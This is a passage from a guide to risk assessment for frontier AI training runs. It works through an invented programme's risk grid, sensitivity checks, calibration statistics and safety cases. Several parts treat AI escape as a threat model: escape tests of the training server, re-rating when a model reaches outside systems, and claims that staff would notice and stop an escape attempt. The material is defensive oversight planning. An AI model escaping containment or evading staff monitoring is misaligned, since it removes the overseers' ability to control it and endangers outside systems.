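A total can also count one event more than once, because the event can appear in several columns. Dezfuli and colleagues note that on crewed missions the same catastrophe can kill the crew and end the mission. A network failure that delays training and ruins its results would count twice, so it might add as much to the total as two separate failures. The assessor should give each event one identifying number and use it in every cell the event affects.

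### Changing one grade at a time

ASEMS tells project teams to check whether small changes in their inputs would change a risk's class. For the invented programme, the assessor moves each grade that lacks high confidence by one level and applies the chief executive's rules again. The assessor starts any unknown grade at "high".

| Change | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|
| Novelty, technical: medium to high | A larger trial comes first |
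| Novelty, schedule: medium to high | The delivery date moves |
| Interfaces or key participants, schedule: low to medium | None |
| Key participants, safety: medium to high | None while training is already on hold |
| Novelty, safety: unknown to medium | None, because the interface cell is still unknown |
| Interfaces, safety: unknown to medium | None, because the novelty cell is still unknown |
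| Both safety unknowns to medium | Training can start |

Lowering any of the three medium grades makes no difference. The usual test, which changes one cell at a time, suggests that neither unknown matters, but the last row shows that resolving both would reverse the decision. When two or more cells block the same decision, the assessor should also change them together.

The results show where more evidence would be useful. The evaluator's punctuality needs no further study. The escape test should come first because it takes only two days, and if it finds an escape route, engineers can repair the server during the six weeks of ability tests.

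### A second team and a reason to start again

A second team should then grade the nine cells without seeing the first team's grades. Measures of rater agreement can summarise the result, but with only nine cells, discussing each difference is more useful. For example, the second team might rate the technical interfaces medium because a ten-day rehearsal may not reveal faults that build up over a hundred days. The first team can test this concern by checking how late such faults appeared in past runs.

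If both teams work from the same fact sheet, they will share its omissions. At least one member of the second team should therefore interview the engineers before reading the sheet. Under ASEMS, if a project appoints an independent safety auditor, the auditor endorses each major update to the estimates.

An assessment also needs to list the events that would invalidate it. ASEMS warns that analysing an outdated design can lead to wrong decisions, and the design of a frontier run may change every week.

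| Event | Cells to rate again |
|---|---|
| Researchers add another new method or change the size of the run | All three novelty cells |
| A model reaches any system outside its test environment | All three safety cells |
| A test score falls outside the range predicted before training | Novelty, technical and safety |
| Engineers change a shared server, the monitoring or access rights | All three interface cells |
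| A supplier or evaluator changes owner, key staff or contract | All three key-participant cells |
| The programme has used half its spare days | All three schedule cells |

The owner of each affected cell has to report the event, but someone else should be able to trigger the new rating. Otherwise, a manager who is behind schedule has a reason to call an unexpected test score normal.

### Comparing grades with what happened

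The tests so far can show that a grade is stable and that two teams agree on it. The developer has to compare old grades with outcomes to find out whether "low" items fail less often than "high" ones. It first defines a failure, for example a loss that is as large as the one in the if–then sentence and occurs within the stated period. In this invented record, the developer has followed 80 technical and schedule items for two years.

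| Original grade | Items | Failed | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| Medium | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| High | 10 | 5 | 50% |

The grades are in the right order, which is encouraging. But more failures came from items graded low than from those graded high, because there were four times as many low items. A manager who watched only the high items would have missed 15 of the 20 failures.

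The record is also too small to show much about the size of the differences. With five failures in ten high items, a 95 per cent confidence interval for their failure rate runs from about 19 to 81 per cent. The developer would need about 120 items at each of the two grades to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 15 and 30 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

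If managers repair the items with high grades, those items will fail less often and their original grades will look too pessimistic. The developer should therefore record what it did about each item and compare outcomes with the grade it gave after the repair. Untreated items are also useful for testing the grades, though managers probably left them alone because they seemed less urgent.

Showing that failures are rare takes many more cases. If *n* similar, independent items have all succeeded, a failure rate of *p* is implausible at the 95 per cent level when (1 − *p*)ⁿ is below 0.05.

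| Claim about "low" items | Cases needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 10 fail | 29 |
| Fewer than 1 in 20 fail | 59 |
| Fewer than 1 in 100 fail | 299 |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 fail | About 30,000 |

A developer that completed three frontier runs a year would need 10,000 years to support the last claim, and the runs would change too much over that time to be treated as similar. Nobody can check a grade for catastrophic risk by counting failures across runs, and the failures needed to correct it would be unacceptable.

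The developer can test its grades for smaller failures that could lead to a catastrophe. For example, it might run 300 escape tests a year, grade how likely each environment is to leak beforehand, and count how many of those graded "low" leak. This would show whether its security staff can recognise a weak environment, but not how often an escaped model would cause a disaster. Small leaks may also have different causes from the worst ones. Still, if one in seven of the environments graded "low" leaks, there is no good reason to trust the team's grades for rarer events.

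### When to use a grade, a number or a safety argument

A grade is enough when every plausible grade would lead to the same action, or when a mistake would be easy to reverse. For example, raising the grade for the evaluator's effect on the schedule from low to medium wouldn't change the action. Most cells in the grid only need to help rank risks and direct effort, which ASEMS says risk classes can do even though they don't measure risk.

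Numbers are worth estimating when two options have the same grade, when losses add up, or when someone has to weigh a cost against a benefit. ASEMS requires quantitative estimates for any cost–benefit analysis. Otherwise, it permits them where the risks are high or uncertain, as with novel technology, and the data are accurate, suitable and complete enough. Both conditions are seldom met, because complete data are scarcest for novel technology. But ASEMS also allows numbers for one part of a system, so a developer can calculate its schedule risk without trying to calculate the chance of a catastrophe.

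A rough probability can be enough to decide whether a trial is worth running. Technical novelty is graded medium with low confidence, and a high grade would require a larger trial. Suppose the trial costs $20 million and would reveal any fault in the new method. Without it, a fault would show after 20 per cent of a $400 million run, at a cost of $80 million. The trial is worth its price if the chance of a fault is above 20/80, or 25 per cent. The head of research may be unable to say whether the chance is 35 or 60 per cent, but either figure justifies the trial.

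*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) argues for at least some numerical estimates because they allow comparisons, show which step of a harmful scenario AI makes easier, and can be given with a level of confidence. It doesn't claim that numbers are more accurate than words, and it warns that people give precise-looking figures too much weight. It also requires a coherent account of how the harm would happen before anyone estimates its probability.

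An estimate built from a list of scenarios also leaves out the risks that nobody identified, so Dezfuli and colleagues warn that it is systematically too low. They suggest judging the size of the shortfall from past experience and from signs such as complexity, novelty and schedule pressure, all of which are common in frontier programmes. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that the problem is especially serious for frontier AI, because people have not yet meaningfully imagined many of the possible harms. It cites American terrorism insurance, in which insurers have to assign losses to attacks that have never happened. This is evidence that people can price imagined events, but not that the prices are accurate.

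Where a failure could do serious and lasting harm to outsiders, and no record of outcomes could test the estimate, the developer should have to produce a safety case. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. It can cover some harms that nobody has listed. For example, if a model can't reach any outside system, its isolation protects those systems even from attacks the assessors didn't imagine.

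Ziosi and colleagues say that methods for building safety cases in frontier AI are at an early stage, with little guidance on how to include the results of a risk analysis. They also leave open whether safety cases suit a technology that changes so fast. A developer's staff may also collect evidence for a conclusion they have already reached, so an outside reviewer should write the strongest case against starting, and the chief executive should read it alongside the safety case.

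| What to require | When | Where in the invented programme |
|---|---|---|
| A grade | Every plausible grade leads to the same action, or a mistake is cheap to reverse | Technical interfaces and key participants |
| Numbers | Losses add up, options share a grade or someone must compare costs, and some evidence exists | The schedule column; technical novelty |
| A safety argument | Failure could do lasting harm to outsiders, and outcomes can't test the estimate | The safety column |

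This programme's safety argument needs at least three claims: that the model can't reach the internet during training, that staff would notice and stop an attempt in time, and that the programme's partners can keep the model secure. Each claim needs a test that could prove it wrong. If the escape test finds a route through the server, the first claim fails, and training can't proceed until someone has closed the route and repeated the test.
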